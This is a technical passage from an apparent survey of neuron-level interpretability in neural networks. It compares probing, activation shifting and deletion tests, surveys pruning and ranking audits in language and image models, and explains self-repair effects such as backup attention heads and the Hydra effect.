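Deletion can only test a network that learned to work with the deleted neuron. To find out whether networks need selective neurons at all, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training itself. They minimised

classification loss − α × average selectivity

so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it.

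In a ResNet18 network trained on 200 classes of small images, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. In a ResNet20 network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. At the strongest setting, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

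Training could have reduced the penalty by moving the same information into combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective weighted sum of neurons in each layer. The selectivity of this sum also fell, though it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers.

These results show that a network can classify well with little selectivity, but not that an ordinary network ignores its selective neurons, because the penalised networks learned a different solution. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs. According to Meta AI (2020), less selective networks are more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately altered images.

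### What a probe can read and what deletion damages

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probes with deletion in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class, they divided a layer's neurons into 16 equal groups, sorting them first by how much more active they were for that class than for others, and then by average activation. They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class. Separately, they set each group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

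Probes were accurate when trained on neurons that were much more active for the class than for others, and also when trained on neurons that were much less active for it. Deleting the less active neurons had no effect on recognising the class. Deleting the neurons that were both the most selective for the class and the most active did the most damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, this lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a kind of bird, never fell by more than 60 in any layer. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, several other groups mattered too.

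Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes find only some of the important neurons, and only because the neurons that carry a concept happen to overlap with those the network uses. Replacing activations with zero may exaggerate the difference between the two sets. If a neuron's activation is already near zero on images of bookcases, setting it to zero changes little, even though its low activation could be part of the network's evidence for a bookcase. Raising the activation to its usual level on other images would test this.

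### Shifting activations toward another label

If deleting a neuron causes errors, the network needs that neuron, but not necessarily for the concept in question. Antverg and Belinkov designed a more specific test for the three rankings whose probe accuracy they had compared. They tried to change one grammatical attribute of a word, such as its gender, without changing anything else about the word.

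To move a word from label z to label z′, they changed each of the top k neurons in the ranking by

hᵢ → hᵢ + αᵢ × (qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z))

where q is the same label average as in the Probeless score. If α were 1, the neuron's average for one label would move exactly to its average for the other. They used 8 for the top neuron and smaller values further down the ranking.

They then ran the remaining layers and looked at the output word. They had left the words visible to the model, so without any change it would almost always reproduce them. They counted an error as a success only if the new word had the same dictionary form but a different label. When they targeted tense, for example, changing "makes" to "made" counted, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" did not.

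Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 of multilingual BERT gave an error rate of 49 per cent, and 37 per cent of all words were successes. Setting the same neurons to zero gave an error rate of 1 per cent and no successes.

Zeroing neurons was generally uninformative. The output usually stayed the same after zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. With more neurons zeroed, the model began to produce common words such as "and", and eventually meaningless punctuation. Redundancy probably explains why shifting works better. After 50 neurons are zeroed, the other 718 still indicate the original gender, but 50 neurons shifted to strongly indicate the opposite gender can outweigh them.

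As they shifted more neurons, the success rate rose and then levelled off. The table gives the success rate at that point in multilingual BERT, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets. Both are averages over layers 2, 7 and 12.

| Attribute | Linear probe | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 8% (83) | 4% (50) | 11% (83) |
| English tense | 42% (57) | 34% (113) | 39% (30) |
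| Spanish number | 26% (103) | 18% (93) | 33% (57) |
| Spanish tense | 22% (107) | 15% (93) | 27% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 28% (77) | 24% (80) | 35% (47) |
| French number | 15% (90) | 12% (110) | 26% (70) |
| French tense | 11% (127) | 5% (100) | 12% (77) |
| French gender | 16% (97) | 13% (87) | 20% (50) |

Probeless usually gave the least accurate probes, but here it had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of attribute and layer. The Gaussian ranking, which was the best for probing with small sets of neurons, had the lowest average success rate for every attribute. Results were closer in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where Probeless had the highest success rate in 11 cases and the linear probe in 8, with 5 ties. Probeless also caused more unrelated errors than the other two rankings, so some of its neurons serve other purposes.

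A success is good evidence that the later layers use at least some of the shifted neurons for that attribute. Shifting random neurons caused few errors, and shifting the bottom-ranked ones caused none.

The comparison between rankings is less reliable because the test favours Probeless. With two labels, the test shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference in averages that Probeless ranks by, so the Probeless list receives the largest possible total shift for any number of neurons. This may partly explain its advantage. Giving every list the same total shift would make the comparison fairer.

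The shifts can also take neurons far outside their normal range. In the earlier example of a hundred noisy neurons, an α of 8 would lower an activation from 0.5 to −7.5, which is seven standard deviations below the average for the other label. The model may never have produced such a value, so its response might not reflect how it normally works.

This may be a minor problem when only one neuron is shifted, but Antverg and Belinkov shifted dozens at once. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) found that the outputs of BERT and Llama models respond almost linearly when one neuron shifts by up to 10 in either direction, although the fit is better for small shifts.

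Newer experiments often set a neuron to a value that it actually takes. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sets selected neurons to the 1st or 99th percentile of their recorded values. Each value is realistic, but setting 30 per cent of the neurons at once may still produce a combination that never occurs on real text. Another option is to copy the value from a matched sentence. In the small model Pythia-70m, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) set a feature that marks plural nouns to its value in the singular version of the sentence. This strongly changed a later feature that helps select plural verbs.

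Antverg and Belinkov also changed only one layer at a time. Later layers can partly recover from changes to earlier ones, as *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports for deletions. A small effect from changing neurons in layer 2 may therefore understate how much the model uses them. A list of neurons for one layer doesn't show which neurons do the same job in the next layer.

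### Detecting a concept and producing it in current models

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar experiment on single positions in the residual streams of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. It gives each position a detection score and a production score. The detection score measures how well the sign of the position's activation separates a concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. The production score, computed from the model's output weights, measures how strongly the position can raise the logits of the concept's tokens. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.11.

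The model does seem to use the detecting positions. When Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the signs of these positions during a run, the logits of the concept's tokens fell by 5 to 22 on average. Flipping random positions had no effect. But the logits fell only after they had flipped about 200 to 500 positions, so deleting or flipping one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

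The evidence about production is weaker. Adding the production pattern to the models made a chosen concept appear in fluent text 60 to 77 per cent of the time. But the pattern was added inside the attention layers, before a matrix that mixes the positions together, so this result doesn't show that the high-scoring positions in the residual stream produce the concept.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a similar division among sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become after the neutral words "In my experience," when the feature is amplified.

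Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One early feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". A later feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

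Choosing features by output score roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the listed tokens. This is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether amplifying a feature promotes those tokens. AxBench, a separate benchmark, is a better test. Arad and colleagues raised the steering score on it from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07.

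A strong probe result at the layer being edited doesn't guarantee that the edit will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Probes could read the relevant information at the edited layer in both models. Changing a single direction there had a clear effect in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, changing one direction had no significant effect, and changing sixteen did general damage without selectively affecting the target. The information in BAGEL may be entangled with abilities the model needs for other tasks.

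## Testing rankings by deleting the neurons they select

A more direct way to compare rankings is to delete the neurons each one selects and measure how much worse the model becomes. Researchers have compared many rankings this way, and the results mostly favour scores that use gradients. But the results also depend on how many neurons researchers delete and what replaces them.

### Deleting from both ends of a ranking

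In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven rankings of the weight-matrix rows in five language models. A row holds the weights that produce one output number of a layer, so setting the row to zero silences that number on every input. In Llama-3.1-8B, two rows feed each MLP hidden unit, and zeroing either one silences the unit. Other rows belong to the attention layers or produce the numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The model has 1,376,256 rows in total.

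The seven rankings were:

- random order
- weight size, the average absolute weight in the row
- weight times input, which multiplies each absolute weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the results
- mean activation, the average absolute value of the row's output
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the numbers that produced it
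- integrated gradients, starting from zero and using 16 steps
- a consensus, which averages each row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients

For each ranking, they deleted the lowest-ranked 30 per cent of rows in one test and the highest-ranked 30 per cent in another, without retraining. If the ranking is good, deleting the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm and deleting the highest-ranked rows should do a great deal. They measured the harm by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average prediction loss. The intact Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 10.6 equally likely tokens. They call the perplexity after deleting the highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after deleting the lowest-ranked rows the validity gap.

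The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with average accuracy on eight standard tests. The intact model's accuracy is 67.1 per cent.

| Ranking | Perplexity, lowest 30% deleted | Perplexity, highest 30% deleted | Accuracy, lowest 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 762,000 | 645,000 | 31.6% |
| Weight size | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8% |
| Weight times input | 360,000 | 976,000 | 28.5% |
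| Mean activation | 140,000 | 931,000 | 29.9% |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 38.3% |
| Consensus | 66 | 1,540,000 | 39.2% |

Deleting the rows with the lowest mean activation, which are supposed to be safe to delete, raised perplexity to about 140,000, slightly worse than guessing evenly among all of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Deleting the same number of rows raised perplexity to only 98 using the integrated gradients ranking and 66 using the consensus ranking. In the remaining four models, deleting 30 per cent of the rows also did far less damage with the three attribution rankings than with the others.

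LRP's perplexity is almost a thousand times lower than that of random deletion, but both models answer questions at about the level of guessing. Even with the two best rankings, the model loses most of its ability. At 10 per cent deletion, however, those two rankings both keep accuracy at about 58 per cent, while LRP keeps it at only 32.5 per cent and random deletion at 31.3 per cent.

The gap is a poor summary of these results. It depends almost entirely on the perplexity after the second deletion, and at 30 per cent that deletion destroys the model under every ranking, including a random one. LRP has the largest gap by far, although its "safe" deletions did much more harm than those of integrated gradients. Mean activation also looks successful by this measure, with a gap of about 790,000. Eswar and colleagues argue that any general shock from deleting rows affects both perplexities and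 so cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If so, the gap for random order should be near zero, but it was −117,000.

Smaller deletions show more clearly that mean activation puts vital rows at both the top and the bottom of its ranking. Deleting its highest-ranked 5 per cent of rows raised perplexity to 715,000, close to the 653,000 for integrated gradients. Deleting its lowest-ranked 5 per cent raised perplexity to 4,175, compared with 13.3 for integrated gradients. As in the four-neuron network, small activations can be paired with large outgoing weights. Ranking attention rows and MLP rows together by size probably makes the problem worse. In the attention layers, the lowest-ranked 30 per cent under mean activation and under LRP overlapped far less than chance would produce, with a Jaccard index of 0.008, compared with 0.17 for LRP's list and a random one.

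Gemma-3-12B is an exception. Deleting the 10 per cent of rows with the lowest mean activation left its perplexity unchanged at 19.0 and its accuracy unchanged at 69.2 per cent. Weight times input did equally well. Deleting the 10 per cent ranked lowest by integrated gradients raised perplexity to 57 and lowered accuracy to 65.2 per cent. Presumably about a tenth of Gemma's rows are nearly inactive and can be identified with the methods that need less compute. At 20 per cent deletion, integrated gradients did better than mean activation, with a perplexity of 71 compared with tens of trillions.

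### Stable rankings and valid ones

Deleting the rows selected by the more stable rankings of Llama-3.1-8B did far more damage than deleting those selected by the less stable ones, although researchers often trust a ranking if it comes out the same on different samples of data. Eswar and colleagues ranked the model's rows on 8 passages of text and again on 128 passages that included those 8. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.994 for mean activation and 0.9998 for weight times input, the two more damaging rankings. It was lower for integrated gradients (0.965), the consensus (0.945) and LRP (0.913).

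A neuron's average activation stabilises after a few passages, whether or not it reflects the neuron's importance, so more data makes the ranking more precise but no more relevant. When neurons were ranked by weight times input, deleting the lowest 30 per cent gave a perplexity of 197,000 if the ranking used 8 passages and 360,000 if it used 128.

Eswar and colleagues' figures support the claim that stability doesn't guarantee validity, but not their stronger claim that the most stable method is the least valid. Deleting rows in random order or by weight size did more damage than deleting them by mean activation, and integrated gradients was both more stable than LRP and better at finding dispensable rows.

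An unstable list can still be a good one, which redundancy would explain. With integrated gradients, the lists of the lowest 30 per cent from 8 and from 128 passages had a Jaccard index of 0.76, so about one entry in seven was different. Perplexity was 123 after deleting the 8-passage list and 98 after deleting the 128-passage list.

### Gradients, activations and pooling

LRP and integrated gradients differ in several ways at once from the methods that need less compute. Shilov and colleagues varied the components of a score separately. For each of eight scores, they picked the top five neurons in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on a million prompts and grouped the neurons that repeatedly appeared together. They then tested the groups on about 850,000 other prompts.

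A group counted as explaining a prompt if it passed three tests within the same set of layers. Deleting the group had to change the next-token distribution substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Deleting all the other MLP neurons in those layers had to change it little (at most 0.2). Deleting the group and those other neurons together had to give a divergence of at least 0.7, since otherwise the layers would not matter for that prompt. The last two deletions again left out the few neurons that matter on a large share of prompts.

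| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the lead over the second prediction | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
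| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The choice of gradient makes little difference, but leaving the gradient out reduces coverage by almost three quarters. Multiplying by the length of the output vector corrects for neurons with small activations and large outgoing weights, but this barely helps because a long output vector can still point in a direction that doesn't affect the next token.

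The shuffled groups are a stricter control than groups of arbitrary neurons would be. Shilov and colleagues made them by taking the groups found with the best score and randomly exchanging neurons between them within each layer, so they still contain only neurons that the best score selected. The activation-only groups did no better than the shuffled groups, but they might still do better than groups of arbitrary neurons. All the figures also depend on how well the grouping step worked.

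Shilov and colleagues also compared their best score, activation times gradient, with an earlier list of 28 neurons in layer 18 that perform addition. Other researchers had found these neurons by a very different method, looking for output vectors that line up with directions that control the answer. The score's top 40 neurons included 17 of the 28, when about 0.08 would be expected by chance. Different methods can therefore agree well when a behaviour depends on a small, well-defined group of neurons.

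All these scores apply to one token of one prompt. To rank neurons for a whole concept, researchers have to pool the scores over tokens and prompts, and this choice can reorder the list. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that support knowledge of different cultures. On each multiple-choice question they took the neuron's highest score at any token, and then added up the questions:

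score of i = Σ P × maxₜ (hₜ × ∂P/∂hₜ)

P is the probability of the correct answer, and hₜ is the neuron's activation at token t. Questions that the model answers confidently count for more. Taking the maximum makes sense if only a few words of a question concern culture, because averaging over all tokens would dilute their effect.

Suppose neuron A scores 0.01 at each of 20 tokens, while neuron B scores 0.1 at one token, −0.1 at another and zero at the rest. By the maximum, B scores ten times as high as A. By the sum, A scores 0.2 and B scores zero. The sum is the right first-order estimate of the effect of deleting a neuron at every token, while the maximum estimates the effect of deleting it only at its most helpful token. A ranking by maximum may therefore look wrong in a test that deletes neurons at every token, even if it correctly ranks the effects of deleting each neuron only at its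 most helpful token.

Pooling over questions also hides variation. The neuron that scored highest overall in Gemma 3 12B had a positive score on only 29 per cent of the questions the model answered with a probability above one half. A ranking based on how often a neuron helps would place it much lower.

Yamamoto and colleagues also scored each neuron on the same prompts with the question removed, leaving only the instructions and the answer choices, and subtracted that score. They discarded neurons that scored highly on simple exercises in spotting a country's name. In Gemma 3 12B this left 8,087 neurons, fewer than 1 per cent of those they considered. Deleting them lowered accuracy on questions about other cultural topics from 64.2 to 37.9 per cent, while deleting random neurons lowered it only to 63.6 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent.

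Accuracy on commonsense questions fell much less in Gemma, from 79.7 to 75.1 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 76.7 to 52.0 per cent, whereas deleting random neurons lowered it only to 72.8 per cent. The Llama list clearly includes many neurons that the model uses for more than culture.

They also tried LAPE, which ranks language neurons by how often they are active, and a version of it for cultures. Deleting the neurons these methods selected in Gemma barely changed its performance on the cultural questions. For most countries the lists were much shorter than those from their own method, but for China the sizes were similar, at 2,462 and 2,667 neurons. The questions were all in English, though, so deleting neurons that matter for writing Chinese would not have affected the results.

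### Agreement, tested by deletion

Deletion can also test the premise behind voting scores, that agreement between methods marks the more informative neurons.

Eswar and colleagues deleted only the rows that LRP and integrated gradients both placed in their lowest 30 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised perplexity only from 10.6, in the intact model, to 10.7. Deleting 30 per cent of rows by the consensus ranking gives a perplexity of 66, but the comparison is unfair because this removes more rows. Of the rows removed, 66 per cent are in the lowest 30 per cent of both methods, so the shared group is about 20 per cent of all rows. Deleting 20 per cent by the consensus ranking still gives a perplexity of 30, so strict agreement does identify rows that are safer to delete.

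They then deleted the rows that only one of the two methods placed in its lowest 30 per cent. Perplexity rose to 28, whichever method had selected the rows. Because 28 is lower than 66, Eswar and colleagues conclude that the rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal than the consensus. But by the same arithmetic, each group contains only about 10 per cent of the rows. Deleting 10 per cent by the consensus ranking gives a perplexity of 16, and deleting twice as many rows on which both methods agree does almost no harm.

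Their conclusion has better support at the top of the ranking. Deleting the rows that only LRP placed in its highest 30 per cent raised perplexity to 3.3 million, and deleting those that only integrated gradients placed in its highest 30 per cent raised it to 1.9 million. Deleting a random tenth of the rows raised it to between 23,000 and 40,000. So agreement is a good guide to which rows one can delete, but it misses many that the model needs, because they appear near the top of only one list. In another part of the audit, sets of rows with little overlap produced the same behaviour.

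Yamamoto and colleagues ran a similar test with two datasets instead of two methods. They applied their method once to questions about everyday knowledge and once to questions about etiquette. The two lists for Gemma 3 12B each contain about 8,000 neurons and share 1,347. This overlap is small (a Jaccard index of 0.09) but about 20 times what chance would produce. The table shows the accuracy after deleting different parts of the lists.

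| Neurons deleted | Number | Everyday knowledge | Etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| On both lists | 1,347 | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| Only on the knowledge list | 6,740 | 51.4% | 51.1% |
| Only on the etiquette list | 6,642 | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| Whole knowledge list | 8,087 | 37.9% | 50.7% |
| Whole etiquette list | 7,989 | 47.4% | 49.7% |

Deleting the shared neurons hurt performance on everyday knowledge more than three times as much per neuron as deleting those found only on the knowledge list. But most of the neurons that matter for etiquette are on just one of the lists, and deleting the shared ones alone lowered the etiquette score by only 1.3 points. Deleting the neurons found only on the knowledge list lowered it by 4.3 points, even though Yamamoto and colleagues had not selected them when ranking neurons on etiquette questions. A neuron's absence from a list is therefore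 weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

The knowledge list also shows some redundancy. Deleting its shared and unshared parts separately lowered performance by 9.0 and 12.8 points, a total of 21.8, while deleting them together lowered it by 26.3. Each part seems to partly compensate for the loss of the other.

### Large weights and retraining

Many pruning methods assume that small weights are the least important. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in image classifiers. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, which is one connection between two neurons in the usual sense.

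One study deleted weights one at a time, ranked them by the accuracy lost, and compared this ranking with a ranking by size. At most about 25 per cent of the top tenth by size was also in the top tenth by accuracy lost. This is up to about two and a half times the 10 per cent expected by chance, although the study describes the overlap as low. The true relationship may be stronger, because deleting one weight from a large network hardly changes its accuracy, so much of the ranking by accuracy lost is noise.

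Changing many weights at once gave a clearer result. In a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, adding the same small constant to the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 45 points. Accuracy fell by 6 points when the constant was added to a random tenth, and by 1 point when it was added to the smallest tenth. Multiplying the weights by a constant gave a larger difference, but that test is biased because it changes large weights the most.

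Chen and colleagues then deleted a tenth of the weights at a time and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. When they deleted the largest tenth, the two ResNet networks stayed at about 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. The networks recovered from the loss of any other tenth. Every tenth contains the same number of weights, so the number lost can't explain the difference, though Chen and colleagues suggest that lost capacity may explain part of it.

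When Chen and colleagues divided the largest tenth of the weights into smaller slices, only the loss of a narrow band around the top 0.1 per cent prevented recovery. Removing other large weights caused immediate damage, so the network used many of them, but it could replace them through retraining. A ranking by immediate damage therefore differs from a ranking by lasting damage. The exact figures are uncertain because Chen and colleagues report no measure of variation between runs.

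### What to put in a deleted neuron's place

The audit of seven rankings and the comparison of eight scores both set deleted neurons to zero. In the four-neuron network, the value used to replace a deleted neuron's output determined whether neuron d, which is 1 on every input, ranked first or scored zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same dependence on the replacement value in the language model Qwen3-0.6B.

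Yavuz gave the model ten questions about capital cities, each with two answers labelled A and B, and measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers, largely by how much the margin fell when each was set to zero, and then replaced the activations of all 12 at the last token of the prompt.

| Replacement for the 12 neurons | Fall in the margin |
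|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Value from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Value from another question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Zero, for 12 random neurons | 0% |

Both measurements are right. Write a neuron's activation on one question as μ + δ, where μ is its average over the questions and δ is what is particular to this one. Suppose each unit of activation adds w to the margin. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the margin by

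w(μ + δ)

while giving it the value from another question, μ + δ′, lowers the margin by

w(δ − δ′)

The average μ cancels out. In Yavuz's neurons, a typical activation was 2.53 in size and differed from the neuron's average on the other questions by only 0.12, about 5 per cent, so exchanging such similar values could hardly change the margin. Zeroing shows that the model depends on these neurons being active, but the other replacements show no dependence on how their activity differs from one capital question to another. There is therefore no sign that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm.

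The margin fell whether the correct answer was A or B, so the neurons can't simply be pushing the model toward one letter. They probably support something more general, such as answering in the required format.

The usual checks would not have revealed this. Zeroing the selected neurons had a large effect, and zeroing random ones had none. When Yavuz zeroed the same 12 neurons on ten new questions, the margin fell by 24 per cent. From these results alone, a researcher might have concluded that the neurons were specific to capital cities.

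Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on another input has limits too, because the result depends on which inputs supply the values. All of Yavuz's questions were about capitals and had the same format. If the 12 neurons signalled that a question was about capitals, their values would be the same on every question, so swapping them would have no effect and the test would not detect their role. Detecting it would require values from questions on other subjects in the same format.

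Zeroing neurons does not always exaggerate their effect. Yavuz also studied questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model must identify the intermediate answer, "Simba", to reach the final answer, "Scar". Yavuz measured the final answer's lead over the intermediate one. In Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question by the effect of zeroing them. Setting them to zero lowered the lead by 131 per cent, so the intermediate answer now scored higher. Giving them their values from another question did about as much harm, lowering the lead by 137 per cent. The activity of these neurons does vary with the question.

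The choice of replacement also affects comparisons between methods. Integrated gradients from zero and activation times gradient both score neurons relative to zero, so a test that sets neurons to zero will tend to confirm their high scores for neurons that are always active at the same level. Subtracting each neuron's score without the question, as Yamamoto and colleagues did, removes many of these neurons, because a neuron that only supports the answer format scores about the same with and without the question.

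A constant neuron misleads someone looking for where a model stores a concept, but removing it is an easy way to make the model smaller. The next layer can be adjusted to make up for the neuron's constant contribution, as lowering a threshold did for neuron d.

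## What the rest of the network does after a deletion

Adjusting the next layer by hand can make up for a missing neuron, but later layers also partly compensate on their own. They read the residual stream, so removing a contribution from it changes what they compute, and this change often offsets part of the deletion's effect. A component that contributes strongly to the right answer in the intact network can therefore seem unimportant in a deletion test.

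### Direct and total effect

After the last layer, the residual stream is the sum of everything the components have added to it. The model divides this vector by its overall size s (this step is called normalisation) and takes the product with a fixed direction u for each token to get that token's logit. If a component added the vector v, its direct effect on the logit is

(v · u) / s

A component's direct effect is its own contribution to the output logit. One run of the intact model gives the direct effect of every component. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers delete the component and let everything after it recompute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) borrowed both terms from the study of causality. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because a deletion removes the direct contribution and may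 also disrupt later components that rely on the component.

It is often smaller. Suppose component P adds 2 to the logit of the correct token, and the logit is 5. After someone deletes P, the logit is 4.2 instead of the expected 3. P's direct effect is 2 and its total effect only 0.8, and a later component has made up the other 1.2. This partial recovery is self-repair, and it can come about in two quite different ways:

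| | Later component opposes P | Later component is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of P | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution of the later component, P present | −1.2 | 0 |
| Contribution of the later component, P deleted | 0 | 1.2 |
| Contribution of everything else | 4.2 | 3 |
| Logit, intact network | 5 | 5 |
| Logit, P deleted | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Logit, only the later component deleted | 6.2 | 5 |
| Logit, both deleted | 4.2 | 3 |

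Deleting P gives the same result in both networks. In the left network, the later component was cancelling part of P's effect and now has nothing to cancel. In the right network, the later component was inactive and has started to perform P's function. Only the right network is redundant in the sense that another component can replace P's function.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of attention heads, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the backup case. They gave GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

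They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Three "name movers" then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contained other names. The margin fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads were now raising the right name's logit directly, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers. The other four were more varied, and one tended to copy the wrong name. The researchers guessed that dropout in training had produced the backups.

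In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups do. On their sentences, setting the three name movers to zero lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups do a real part of the repair. That loss is about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained in direct effect, presumably because other components also reacted.

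### Whole layers in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same effect in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on another prompt, then recorded the logit of the model's original top answer. They repeated this with 15 different replacement prompts.

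Direct and total effects were only weakly related in most layers, and for most prompts the direct effect was larger. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after a deletion. In their main example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and lower it less after the removal of an attention layer that supported the answer. Both processes in the table above therefore occurred. Together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. The MLP layers' share of the response grew deeper in the network, and they provided almost all of it for deletions at layer 23.

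Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training itself may occasionally break a component and so favor robustness, but they did not test this.

### Repair of several kinds

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single attention heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment used a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B, and they repeated it in other model families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

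self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if deleting a head removes its entire direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, even for the same head. It ranged from almost no repair to overcompensation by later components, which left the model doing better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and they identified two sources of it.

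Normalisation is one source of this repair. Deleting a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the deleted head supplied 0.5 of it. If the divisor falls by 2 per cent, the remaining 9.5 becomes about 9.7, so rescaling alone has made up 0.2 of the missing 0.5. This explains why the effect of a deletion was partly offset even in Pythia's last layer, where no other head or MLP comes afterwards. On the tokens where a head had its largest direct effect, rescaling made up for very roughly 30 per cent of that effect. It is hard to call this redundancy, because no other component takes over the deleted head's function.

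The other source is neurons that erase earlier output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the head's direct effect is x, but deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda looked for such neurons in the last MLP layer of four models. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens examined. Picking the best of the layer's 11,008 neurons separately for each token exaggerates the importance of such neurons, since many others shift slightly in both directions and largely cancel out. The best neurons also change with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of tokens. A ranking averaged over many prompts would therefore place most repairing neurons low.

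### The dose scale

A deletion experiment compares the network only with and without a component, so it can't show whether a later neuron switches on once the signal is gone or responds in proportion to the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed the signal in steps. They argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later components already work against the main one in the intact model, and a deletion lifts this opposition.

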